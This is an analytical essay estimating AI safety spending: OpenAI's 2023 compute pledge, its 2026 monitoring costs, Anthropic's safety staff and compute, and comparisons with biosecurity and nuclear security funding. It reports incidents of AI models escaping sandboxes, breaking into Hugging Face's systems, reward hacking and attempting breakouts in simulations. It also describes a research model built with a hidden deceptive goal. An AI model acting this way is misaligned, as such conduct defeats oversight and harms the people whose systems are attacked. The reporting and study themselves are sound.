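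The $120 million is four-fifths of the 2023 tally's total for the whole field in 2022, but it is small beside government spending on the other two fields. Even the Nonproliferation and Arms Control line in the NNSA request is larger, at $214 million. The dedicated part of the 2014 US biodefense request was about seven times the $120 million, and the $200 million broad subtotal is less than 2% of the $11.27 billion in the 2023 crosscut. These comparisons set several governments' AI spending against American spending alone, so the real gap is wider. AISI's extra £120 million would narrow it only slightly, by $40 million a year if the money covers four years or $54 million a year if it covers three.

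## OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, promised to put a fifth of its compute into making future AI systems safe. Comparing this promise with the $120–200 million a year in public AI safety budgets requires converting it into dollars, which depends on the company's compute bill and on what total the fifth referred to. OpenAI never settled that total, and the possible readings differ in value by a factor of four or more.

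### The pledge and what the team received

In the announcement, OpenAI committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It set up a team for the work, called Superalignment, under its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike. OpenAI described the team as its "chief basic research bet" and said it expected many other teams to contribute. The pledge covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. The four years run until July 2027.

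OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, days after Sutskever and Leike left. In a Fortune article, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cited about six anonymous sources who said the team had never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI reviewed its compute budget every quarter, and when the team asked for extra chips between reviews, managers routinely refused.

One source told Kahn that nobody had defined how to measure the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, or 5% a year adding up to 20%. It could also have meant 1% or 2% a year for three years and the rest in the fourth, in which case OpenAI had not yet broken its promise when it closed the team.

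The sources were close to a disbanded team and may have a grievance, but Leike made the same complaint under his own name, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The sources disagreed about when the shortage started. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, and lost his influence once Altman returned. Another said the team had been short of compute from the start.

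US senators asked OpenAI that summer whether it would honour the pledge. The company replied that the commitment "was always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company", over several years, and that it was still being upheld. Altman repeated this on 1 August 2024 in a post quoted in Windows Central's *Sam Altman re-prioritizes safety processes at OpenAI*. He promised "at least 20% of the computing resources" but mentioned neither the 2023 base nor the deadline, so a reader could easily think he meant a fifth of everything OpenAI had. Windows Central added to the confusion by reporting "at least" as "up to".

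OpenAI's reply has some basis in the original text, in which the company expected other teams to contribute. But the pledge was for the control of superintelligent systems, and "safety efforts" across a company can also include keeping a chatbot from giving offensive answers. In effect, the reply counted a broader range of work than the pledge covered.

In April 2026, the New Yorker published a more specific figure in an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz (Semafor, *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness*, 2026). According to Tech Brew, they found that the team got around 1–2% of OpenAI's compute, on its oldest hardware. Even if the pledge meant only 5% a year, that would be between a fifth and two-fifths of what OpenAI owed. The New Yorker's account agrees with Kahn's, although both may rely on some of the same people.

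### What the pledge was worth

The research group Epoch AI estimates how much computing power the largest AI developers use, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's total at the end of 2023 at about 103,000 H100 equivalents, a fifth of which is about 20,600. OpenAI probably had fewer chips running in July, but "secured" may also have covered chips it had contracted for but not yet received.

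Renting 20,600 H100s at $2 an hour each, a round number close to 2024 prices, costs about $360 million a year. The pledge was worth that much if OpenAI owed the full fifth every year. If it owed 5% a year, the pledge was worth $90 million a year, still more than half the estimated $150 million spent on AI safety worldwide in 2022.

At the same price, the 1–2% that the team reportedly received would have been worth $18–36 million a year. In the 2023 tally of AI safety spending, the total for all company teams was only $32 million. So the compute for one team of about 25 people, who complained of having too little, may have cost as much as that total. This supports the compiler's suspicion that the company figure was too low.

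### The compute OpenAI moved in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test escaped their sandbox, an isolated test environment, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, then an unreleased model, had reached the "critical" level of cyber risk under the company's own rules. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

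"We've shifted a lot of compute, not just to alignment research," Altman told the journalist Alex Heath when discussing the pause, "but also to these new monitoring systems." The newsletter thezvi quotes this remark and Altman's comment that it was "a good time to slow down". The Deep View reports that he also spoke of moving researchers to this work. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026), an article for TIME, also describes a shift of resources towards safety. Altman's statement doesn't include a figure for how much compute OpenAI shifted.

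OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published the same day, does put a number on the compute needed for monitoring, at "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored". Inference means running a model rather than training it. The monitoring system checks a model's internal activity at every step and passes anything suspicious to automated investigators, which need more compute. They examine what the model did and the reasoning it wrote down, and can alert staff.

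This 20% is unrelated to the 20% promised in 2023, though one OpenAI employee joked that it meant "superalignment achieved". The 2023 figure was a share of all the compute OpenAI had secured, whereas the new one is the extra compute that monitoring adds to certain work: training by trial and error and evaluations in which the more capable models use tools, plus all use of Astra with tools. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that the company did not say how much of its total compute it monitors. Heath (2026), in *Will Anthropic slow down?*, also distinguishes the two figures but still considers the extra compute a substantial "compute tax".

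Without that missing share, nobody outside OpenAI can calculate what monitoring costs. At 20%, monitoring $5 billion of work a year (an invented number) would cost $1 billion. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says monitoring now covers most internal and external deployments of frontier models, so the total cost has probably risen since August. But the 20% was an estimate for research workloads, and checking an ordinary customer chat may cost much less.

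Experts told Fortune that the compute OpenAI used to investigate the Hugging Face break-in probably cost $4–15 million (*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). The top of that range, for a single piece of safety work, is a tenth of the 2022 estimate for the whole field.

### What one percent comes to

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That is about three times its 2025 spending. Epoch AI also finds that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research, which includes training new models, and serving users. The table assumes the same split for 2026.

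| Share going to safety | Of all compute ($50 billion) | Of research compute ($25 billion) |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1% | $500 million | $250 million |
| 5% | $2.5 billion | $1.25 billion |
| 20% | $10 billion | $5 billion |

Even the smallest amount in the table is larger than the $120–200 million in public AI safety budgets. Those budgets equal 0.24–0.4% of OpenAI's compute bill, and a company could move that much compute into or out of safety work at a quarterly review without announcing it.

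The percentage of compute OpenAI spends on safety could alone also determine whether AI safety spending is well behind nuclear security spending or roughly level with it. At 1% of all compute, OpenAI's safety work would cost more than twice NNSA's budget line for Nonproliferation and Arms Control ($214 million), but much less than the agency's whole nonproliferation account ($2.39 billion). At 5% it would slightly exceed that account. At 20% it would equal the $10 billion that 80,000 Hours guesses all governments spend on reducing nuclear risk.

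The other inputs are also uncertain, but much less so than the safety share. Brockman's $50 billion is planned spending, and the split between research and serving users may have changed. If research took 60% of the money this year, 1% of research compute would be $300 million. But raising the safety share from 1% to 20% would multiply the result by twenty.

Other labs also have enough computing power for a small share of it to matter. Epoch AI's median estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI at the end of 2025 add up to 6.1 million H100 equivalents. One percent of that is about 61,000, or three times OpenAI's entire 2023 pledge.

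### The ratio of safety to capability

The same percentages give the ratio of a lab's spending on safety to its spending on capability. If 1% of OpenAI's research compute goes to safety and the rest to capability, the ratio is 1 to 99. At 5% it is 1 to 19, and at 20% it is 1 to 4. Research compute is a better basis for this ratio than total compute, because the chips that answer customers' questions don't make the next model more capable. An analyst who uses research compute also has to leave out the cost of monitoring customers' conversations, so that both sides of the ratio cover the same activities.

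Safety can become much less neglected even if its share of spending stays the same. OpenAI spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). One percent of that spending was $68 million in 2024 and $163 million in 2025, and would be $500 million in 2026. A lab that kept safety at 1% would therefore have increased its safety budget more than sevenfold in two years. By the formula for neglectedness, an extra dollar would raise that budget by about one-seventh of the percentage it would have in 2024. Someone worried about whether precautions are keeping up with development would see no improvement, since spending on capability would have grown just as fast.

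Neither measure includes the cost of delays. Two weeks of OpenAI's research compute cost nearly $1 billion at the 2026 rate. The pause in August covered only part of that research, and OpenAI may have used the idle chips for something else, so the pause presumably cost much less. Even so, OpenAI describes "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its new security rules, and hardly any of that would be counted as compute spent on safety.

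### Why the dollar value may mislead

OpenAI's 2023 pledge was for a share of the computing power it had at the time, which is now a small part of what it uses. By the end of 2025 the company had about 1.74 million H100 equivalents, so it could keep its promise of 20,600 by devoting 1.2% of its total to safety. Epoch AI expects roughly fourfold growth again in 2026, which would reduce that to about 0.3%. In a memo to investors, described in Mint's *Why was Claude Mythos really delayed?*, OpenAI forecast about 30 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2030, up from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023.

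Counting chips can overstate a safety team's share of computing power if the team gets older ones. Epoch AI rates a GB200, one of Nvidia's newer chips, at about 2.5 times an H100. If a company's fleet consists almost entirely of GB200s and its safety team gets 1% of the chips, all of them H100s, the team has about 0.4% of the computing power. Measuring compute in dollars can also mislead, because rental prices change. A one-year rental of an H100 cost about $3 an hour in 2023 and a little over $2 in 2024, so renting 10,000 of them for a year would cost $263 million at $3 and about $175 million at $2. Epoch AI reports that rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026, which could have increased the dollar value of a safety team's compute even if the team ran no more experiments.

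Some safety compute goes to tests that a company would need anyway to release a product. An AI agent that breaks out of its test environment or cheats on its tasks is a legal risk and a poor product, so a company that cared only about profit would still pay to catch it. Joshua Saxe, whom thezvi quotes, sees OpenAI's pause as a company pursuing its own interest. A monitor that catches a dangerous agent still reduces risk, whatever the motive for buying it, but most of this compute belongs in the broad count, along with hospital preparedness and missile-warning satellites. How to classify the work of the labs' safety teams is a separate question.

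Outside researchers can't use most of this compute either. In February 2026 OpenAI promised $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund AISI created for independent research, as Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports. At $50 billion a year, OpenAI spends that much on compute in about 80 minutes. The company argued that frontier labs are best placed to do research that needs a lot of compute, while outsiders can explore ideas that don't fit a lab's plans. This division of labour is reasonable, but billions of dollars of compute inside a lab would do little for a university group with a different theory, and that group's part of the field could remain badly neglected.

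In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations that will examine its models and safeguards, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside the company for four months, with compute for their own tests. Thezvi welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of Altman's pledge in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

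### Minimum shares and disclosure

In 2023 the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, with more than twenty co-authors, urged large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. A third of OpenAI's research compute in 2026 would be about $8.3 billion.

A minimum share is simple and, unlike the 2023 pledge, grows with the company. It also limits the advantage a lab can gain by neglecting safety, provided all its competitors face the same rule. Ethan Mollick, who studies how people use AI, responded to the monitoring figure by calling for common policies and standards across the labs.

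The obvious way for a lab to get around a 20% minimum is to relabel existing work as safety. It could count its spam filters, ordinary product testing and data centre security towards the target. OpenAI's reply to the senators shows how easily the meaning of safety can expand, from control of superintelligence to safety efforts across the company. Regulators would have to define safety narrowly enough to prevent such relabelling, but broadly enough to include useful work that also improves products.

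A minimum would also reward methods that use more compute. If one lab's monitoring adds 20% to its compute use and another's catches the same misbehaviour while adding only 5%, the first lab would look more committed to safety. Some research needs hardly any compute, including the work in economics and game theory that the Alignment Project supports. A small team may also struggle to use a large allocation well. A fifth of OpenAI's 2023 fleet would have given each member of the Superalignment team more than 800 H100s. One of Kahn's sources said that a lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas, which suggests that the right amount was more than the team got, but nobody has shown that it was 20%.

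Altman supports a different approach in Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman reveals ‘two ways AI progress could go very badly’*: independent auditors, shared standards for monitoring and misalignment, and a federal law with the same safety requirements for all frontier labs. Applying such standards would test whether the safeguards work, which matters more than how much they cost. But donors still wouldn't know how much money AI safety already receives, so they couldn't tell how neglected it is.

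Requiring labs to disclose the share of computing power they give to safety would answer that question at a lower cost than requiring a minimum share. A useful rule would require each lab to publish the total from which its share is calculated, the period covered and the types of chip. Labs would also have to report research into controlling advanced AI separately from product testing and monitoring. With those details, analysts could apply their own definitions of safety.

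Companies could object that compute is a commercial secret, because rivals might work out a lab's research plans from how it divides its chips. That may be a good reason to delay publication by a year or leave out individual projects, but it is a weaker reason to withhold a single percentage. It is especially weak for OpenAI, which has published its total computing capacity for three years in a row and used the figures to convince investors that it was ahead of Anthropic.

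Someone would also have to check the figures. Outside assessors like those now working at OpenAI could do this if their agreements covered budgets, but they currently assess alignment and safeguards. Under Apollo's agreement, OpenAI may ask for confidential information to be removed from published reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may then explain how the removal affects its conclusions. If a lab treated its safety share as confidential, readers would at least learn that the assessors had seen the figure but could not publish it.

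## Safety teams inside frontier AI companies

In the 2023 tally of AI safety spending, the safety teams of all companies accounted for about $32 million in 2022. The labs are now much larger and describe a wide range of work as safety. Even a single company can use more than one definition. The headings of Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* are security, safeguards against dangerous use, alignment and policy. But when Anthropic measured how much of its compute went to safety in July 2026, the examples it gave were alignment, interpretability (studying what happens inside a model) and evaluations, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026).

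### Two tests for what counts

This work belongs in the dedicated count if the company would not do it for commercial reasons alone and it reduces catastrophic risk more than it speeds up capabilities. Work the company would pay for anyway belongs in the broad count, as long as it reduces catastrophic risk. The classifications below are judgements, and individual projects will differ.

| Activity | Commercial reasons enough? | Cuts risk more than it speeds up capabilities? | Where it belongs |
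|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and interpretability research | Partly | Usually | Dedicated |
| Dangerous-capability testing | Partly | Yes | Dedicated |
| Monitoring of deployed agents | Mostly | Probably | Broad |
| Misuse filters | For fraud, yes; for weapons, less so | For weapons and major cyberattacks | Split |
| Information security | Mostly | Probably | Broad |
| Training models to follow instructions | Yes | Unclear | Broad at most |
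| Content moderation | Yes | No | Neither |

The first test is hard to apply strictly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Fortune that businesses want models that are easy to control and understand (Semafor, *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO*, 2025). If he is right, the market would pay for a good part of alignment research. Lazzaro (2024) adds that distrust of OpenAI may have helped rivals such as Anthropic attract researchers, so a safety team can also benefit a company by helping it recruit. If any commercial benefit disqualified a project, hardly any would count as dedicated. A more useful version of the test is whether the company would spend about as much if nobody there worried about catastrophe. By that standard, research into whether future models might deceive their developers still counts as dedicated, because few customers are asking for it.

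Dangerous-capability testing checks whether a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. A bad result can delay a product, which gives a purely commercial company a reason to test less thoroughly. The tests themselves can also do harm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained access to real computer systems during tests because a misconfiguration left an outside evaluator's test environment connected to the internet.

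Most agent monitoring, such as OpenAI's, is something a company would pay for anyway. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working on its main internal platform at any one time. It screened every action they took and blocked about one decision in 47,000, according to Soni in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. There were more than a billion decisions that month, so at least 21,000 were blocked. But monitoring also makes it safer to hand more research over to AI, so it could speed up capabilities progress.

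Misuse filters serve both safety and commercial purposes. In July 2026 Anthropic was recruiting 32 specialists to stop people using its models for nuclear weapons development, explosives, cybercrime and financial fraud, according to the OECD's *Anthropic Hires AI Safety Experts to Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* (2026). Any bank would pay for the work on fraud. Enforcing the rules also protects the company from competitors. Anthropic estimates that 5–7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms, and Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* says these probably include rival labs training their own models on Claude's answers.

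The table omits Anthropic's fourth heading, policy, because its value depends on what the company lobbies for. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin criticizes a draft federal bill that he says Anthropic had been quietly circulating. The bill would let the government halt a model's training only by proving an imminent risk to a court, and each order would expire after 45 days. Anthropic might see the bill as protection against arbitrary shutdowns, but someone who agrees with Wiblin would leave the cost of promoting it out of every count.

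### The hard case: training from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual way to make a language model helpful. Workers choose the better answer in each of many pairs. Developers use these choices to train a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer, then adjust the first model so that its answers score well on the second.

There are two arguments for counting training on human judgement as safety work. It is one way to teach a model what it should and shouldn't do, which nobody can write down in full. A powerful system that ignored its instructions would also be more dangerous than one that followed them.

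But labs would certainly do RLHF for profit. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a small model trained with RLHF to those from a model more than a hundred times larger without it. Making models so much more useful attracted customers and investors, whose money paid for more capable models. RLHF therefore fails the first test. Whether it passes the second depends on how fast AI would have progressed without it, which nobody can measure.

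Counting research into the limits of RLHF separately from its routine use solves part of the problem. Vox's 2023 profile of Anthropic, *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*, describes an experiment in which Evan Hubinger's team set out to build a version of Claude with a public goal, such as giving helpful answers, and a hidden goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. The team wanted to see whether standard RLHF would remove the deception. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan warned that it might, and Hubinger replied that they would then not know whether they had tried hard enough to make the model deceptive. The experiment would belong in the dedicated count whatever its result, but the RLHF that Anthropic uses to prepare Claude for customers would not.

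This distinction matters because the sums are so different. If a lab spent $20 million on experiments of this kind and $1 billion on preparing models for release (both numbers are invented), counting the release work would make its safety budget 51 times as large.

### Counting publications

Without budget figures, one researcher tried to measure the labs' priorities from what they publish. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (January 2026) covers 59 posts on OpenAI's blog since 2016, 86 on Anthropic's since 2021 and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. Gemini, a language model, estimated from each title the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. The researcher then rounded the safety probability to yes or no and fitted a curve for each company to show how safety's share of publications changed over time.

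Anthropic's share fell steadily, OpenAI's rose, and DeepMind's rose slightly from a lower level. The author concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company mostly dates from around 2023, and that someone judging only by current output might rank it equal to OpenAI.

Readers found serious problems with this. One pointed out that the program had not searched a separate website where Anthropic publishes much of its alignment work, and listed 15 missing items as examples. If, for illustration, half of the 86 Anthropic posts were about safety, adding those 15 would raise the share to 57%. The author accepted the correction and planned a second version. The omission could also explain some of the decline, if Anthropic moved more of its safety posts to the other site over time.

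Another reader objected to the DeepMind figure because the company does a lot of scientific research unrelated to its Gemini models and can publish it freely. If 30 of the 233 papers were about safety, the share would be 13%, but leaving out 100 science papers would raise it to 23% (again with invented numbers). The reader added that labs seldom publish research that improves their best models, which makes all three safety shares look too high. The author had expected labs to publish successful results after about six months, but the reader answered that outsiders can't calculate the share at all without private data.

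The study gives a two-page blog post the same weight as a year-long project by ten people, a weakness its author acknowledges. OpenAI averaged about six posts a year, which is too few to support a firm trend.

### How many people work on safety

In March 2026 the technology columnist Parmy Olson published an estimate of how many people work on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The labs had refused to give her figures, so she asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources. Her column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026), reprinted in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, counts 373 people working full time on safety, about 3% of the four companies' more than 11,000 employees. Olson found this disturbingly low. Anthropic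 had 119 of the 373.

The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Glass.ai included people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts and people who took part in bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws. It also included staff who try to keep chatbots from harming users' mental health, which has little to do with catastrophic risk. But it may have missed people who work on safety without mentioning it online. OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all said the figures were too low, though none offered a better number. Anthropic said its figure "materially understates" the number of people whose job is reducing the risks of advanced AI.

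Olson also notes that one person was the main author of the 84-page constitution that sets out how Claude should behave. She takes this as a sign of thin staffing, but it could equally show that headcount is a poor measure of influence, since the document shapes every version of the model.

### What the payroll might cost

Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public has produced the most detailed financial information about any independent lab. But in its draft prospectus, the company did not disclose how much it spends on safety research and said the returns on that spending were unclear, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Anthropic also said in the draft that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers.

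Anthropic's public filing of October 2026 gives a rough ceiling on average pay. In the first half of the year, the company had revenue of $16.3 billion, an operating loss of $693 million and compute and infrastructure costs of $8.95 billion, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. Its other costs were therefore about $8 billion. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* reports about 5,300 employees at the end of September, which puts those other costs at about $3 million per employee at an annual rate. The workforce was presumably smaller in the first half, which would raise that figure, but the money also had to pay for marketing, offices and lawyers.

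The table assumes that a safety employee costs $500,000 to $1.5 million a year, including shares and benefits but not compute. The lower figure is somewhat above the $350,000 that the Institute for Progress allows for a senior American civil servant. The low case assumes that only about half of the 373 people in Glass.ai's estimate work on catastrophic risks. To allow for the labs' objections, the high case uses three times Glass.ai's estimate, or a tenth of all employees.

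| Safety staff at the four labs | At $500,000 each | At $1.5 million each |
|---|---:|---:|
| 200 | $100 million | $300 million |
| 373 | $187 million | $560 million |
| 1,100 | $550 million | $1.65 billion |

The lowest estimate is three times the 2023 tally's figure for all companies and close to the $120 million in public budgets dedicated to AI safety. The highest is more than two-thirds of what NNSA requested for nonproliferation and counterterrorism. Including Meta and the Chinese labs would raise these totals.

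### Anthropic's published share of compute

Payroll may be a smaller part of safety teams' cost than computing power. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development during one week in July went to safety. For research led by AI, the share was 12%. OpenAI has never published a comparable figure for its pledge of a fifth of its computing power.

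Anthropic's compute and infrastructure bill for July to September 2026 was just under $10 billion, or almost $40 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. If half of that went to research and development, as at OpenAI in 2025, 6% of the research and development spending would be $1.2 billion a year. If only 30% did, it would be $720 million. Both figures are far above Anthropic's safety payroll, which would be $60–180 million a year for the 119 people Glass.ai found.

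Those 119 people would each be using $6–10 million of compute a year. OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly got about $1 million per person. The difference could mean that Anthropic provides much more compute per person, that automated tests now use most of the compute, or that Anthropic has more than 119 safety staff, as it claims.

One week is a small sample, and safety's share would have looked smaller than usual during a large training run and larger in a quiet week. Anthropic also counted compute that helped safety and capabilities equally as capabilities work, which makes the 6% conservative. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, recommend a similar rule for limiting how much compute labs use for capabilities. They would rather classify harmless work as capabilities than let a company evade the limit by relabeling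 its work. When used to measure neglectedness, such a rule makes AI safety look more neglected than it is, because it leaves out every doubtful case.

Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to let independent evaluators working inside the company monitor figures like these. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, calls for every frontier lab to report regularly how it divides its compute among AI research, safety research and customer use, with outside auditors checking the reports. Compute alone would still be a misleading measure, because safety research usually needs less of it than training large models does. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, suggest also tracking how researchers spend their time and whether automation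 is speeding up capabilities more than safety.

### The 150 engineers

In a post on 31 August 2026, Anthropic said it had temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. This was part of a company-wide effort that began in early April, when its security team decided that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Some researchers also left model training for a time to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped work on most new features. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

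If the engineers spent three months on this, they contributed about 38 person-years, which would cost $19–56 million at the pay assumed above. Treating the move of all 150 as permanent would overstate the cost fourfold, at $75–225 million a year.

A philanthropic count would exclude all of this spending, since no donor paid for it. A broad count would include all of it, because one aim was to prevent the theft or sabotage of powerful models. A dedicated count would exclude the work on reliability and privacy, which mostly serves customers. Anthropic has not said how many engineers worked in each area. If a third worked on security, they would account for $6–19 million. But security work protects trade secrets as well as the public, so a strict analyst would exclude it too.

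Like the guards at American warhead plants, the engineers are hard to include in a quality-adjusted count, because they were largely containing a danger that Anthropic had created by building the models. Some of the changes still seem valuable. Anthropic cut the number of accounts with permanent access to model weights, the files that contain a trained model, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Those measures make it harder to steal a model and harder for a model to reach outside systems. They should probably count for much more than privacy work, though nobody has measured how much more.

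### Should lab work count in full?

One argument for counting company safety spending in full is that labs have the most capable models before anyone else, and their researchers can examine the models' internals and change how they are trained. Anthropic was founded on the belief that leading on safety requires building such models.

Labs can also immediately apply what they learn. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after noticing signs of reward hacking, which means earning a good score without doing the task. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the environments. To see what such flaws can do, its researchers then trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems.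 It had not behaved that badly before this training, and neither had several of Anthropic's public models. A university group could hardly have run this experiment, which required real training environments and a frontier model.

The first reason to discount spending on these teams is a conflict of interest. A lab that judges its own model too dangerous loses money, so its staff have a reason to see the evidence favourably. Anthropic admits that its reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks of automated research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that the report does not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey cited in the report provides little evidence about the overall risk.

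Company safety teams can also close or lose their leaders. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team within a year of creating it. Mrinank Sharma, the head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, resigned in February 2026, writing that he had seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. Donors can also withdraw funding, as the FTX fund's grants showed, but a company can close a team as soon as its priorities change and keep the results private. Safety researchers at DeepMind have reportedly found it harder to get resources or permission to publish. Unpublished work may still make one lab's models safer, but it doesn't help competitors improve theirs.

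One reader of the publication study went much further and argued that no lab does any work that could prevent extinction, and that the world would be slightly safer without the safety teams because it would be easier to campaign for closing the labs. On that view, the labs' safety spending does more harm than good. The reward-hacking work makes this hard to accept as a blanket judgement, unless one assumes that better safety work mainly helps labs justify building faster.

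The conflict of interest affects some kinds of lab work more than others. A company has a strong incentive to find a flaw that lets its agents attack a customer, but much less incentive to conclude that it should cancel a profitable model. Any discount should therefore apply mostly to a lab's judgements about whether its own models are safe enough, and less to technical research that others can check.

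Pay for the 373 people Glass.ai counted, plus the estimate for Anthropic's safety compute, comes to roughly $0.9–1.8 billion a year, excluding compute at the other labs. If this spending were counted at half weight, it would come to $450–880 million, not far below the $1 billion that 80,000 Hours gives for each of nuclear security and biosecurity after adjusting for quality. At a tenth of its full weight, it would come to $90–180 million, and AI safety would again look several times more neglected than either field.

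## Private spending on pandemic preparedness and nuclear plant safety

A comparison that counts AI labs' spending on staff and computing power for safety should also count drug companies' spending on pandemic preparedness and utilities' spending on reactor protection. American reactor operators pay roughly $2 billion a year for security, safety upgrades and regulator fees, but very little of this lowers the risk of nuclear war. Drug companies' own spending on rare biological threats is harder to identify because much of the money they receive and spend comes from governments.

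### Why companies avoid rare threats

Bringing a new drug to market costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which a company normally recovers through years of sales, but almost nobody needs an anthrax treatment in an ordinary year. *The Project BioShield Act*, a 2014 Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress, reports that the industry blamed this lack of a market for how few such products existed after the 2001 attacks.

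In an example with invented numbers, a treatment costs $200 million to develop and has a one-in-three chance of working. If it works, an attack would bring in $2 billion of sales, but the chance of an attack while the treatment is on the market is 5%. The company's expected revenue is therefore about $33 million, so it doesn't invest. If the government promises to buy $900 million worth of a successful treatment, expected revenue from that promise alone is $300 million, which is more than the development cost, so the company has reason to invest.

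Under Project BioShield, which Congress created in 2004, the US health department makes promises of this kind. It can agree on a quantity and price up to ten years before it expects delivery. It can pay up to half the contract's value as the company passes development milestones, and it pays the rest only on delivery.

The first BioShield contract left the company with most of the risk. In 2004 the department promised VaxGen $879 million for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine. VaxGen missed a milestone, and the department cancelled the contract in 2006. The company kept only about $2 million, for security upgrades. This arrangement protects taxpayers but is risky for a small company.

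In 2006 Congress created BARDA, which can pay for development before a product is ready for a BioShield contract. From 2009 to 2013 Congress moved about $1.8 billion of BioShield's original $5.6 billion to BARDA. This helped companies pay for development but left BioShield less money for guaranteed purchases. Developers say a fund set aside for many years makes it easier to raise money from investors, but in 2014 Congress switched BioShield to yearly funding.

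The Alliance for Biosecurity, a coalition of drug companies and their partners, says that BioShield's products "have no commercial market". For fiscal 2027 it asked Congress for $1 billion for BioShield and $1.4 billion for BARDA, compared with $850 million and $1.05 billion in 2026 (Alliance for Biosecurity, 2026). Its members would receive much of that money, so they have an interest in saying there is no market. But the claim is hard to dispute for anthrax or smallpox products, because governments are almost the only buyers.

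The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), founded in 2017, pays companies and universities to develop vaccines against diseases such as Lassa fever and Nipah, which mostly threaten countries that could not afford a large guaranteed purchase. Developers don't need sales to recover the costs that CEPI covers. In return, CEPI asks for terms that keep the vaccines available to poorer countries. Most of CEPI's money comes from governments and foundations, so an analyst should not count its grants again as company spending.

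### Which part is private

The health department committed $3.3 billion of BioShield's original fund to companies. This was public money, even if a company later spent it on its own laboratories. BARDA's contracts are also public money, and they are already in ASPR's budget.

The private contribution is what a company spends on preparedness and never recovers from a government, for example on a vaccine that fails. Federal budgets don't record this spending, and it is hard to infer from a contract's value because milestone payments may cover most of one company's costs but only a small part of another's.

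Drug companies also spend well over $100 billion a year worldwide on research of all kinds, some of which helps with preparedness even though it was done for other reasons. BioShield spent $157 million on Neupogen, a drug that raises blood cell counts, to treat radiation injuries, but Amgen had developed and sold it for cancer patients long before. Work on antivirals and vaccine technology can also be useful in a pandemic. Counting all of this research as biosecurity would be like counting all model training as AI safety. A broad count should include some fraction of it, but any particular fraction would be a guess.

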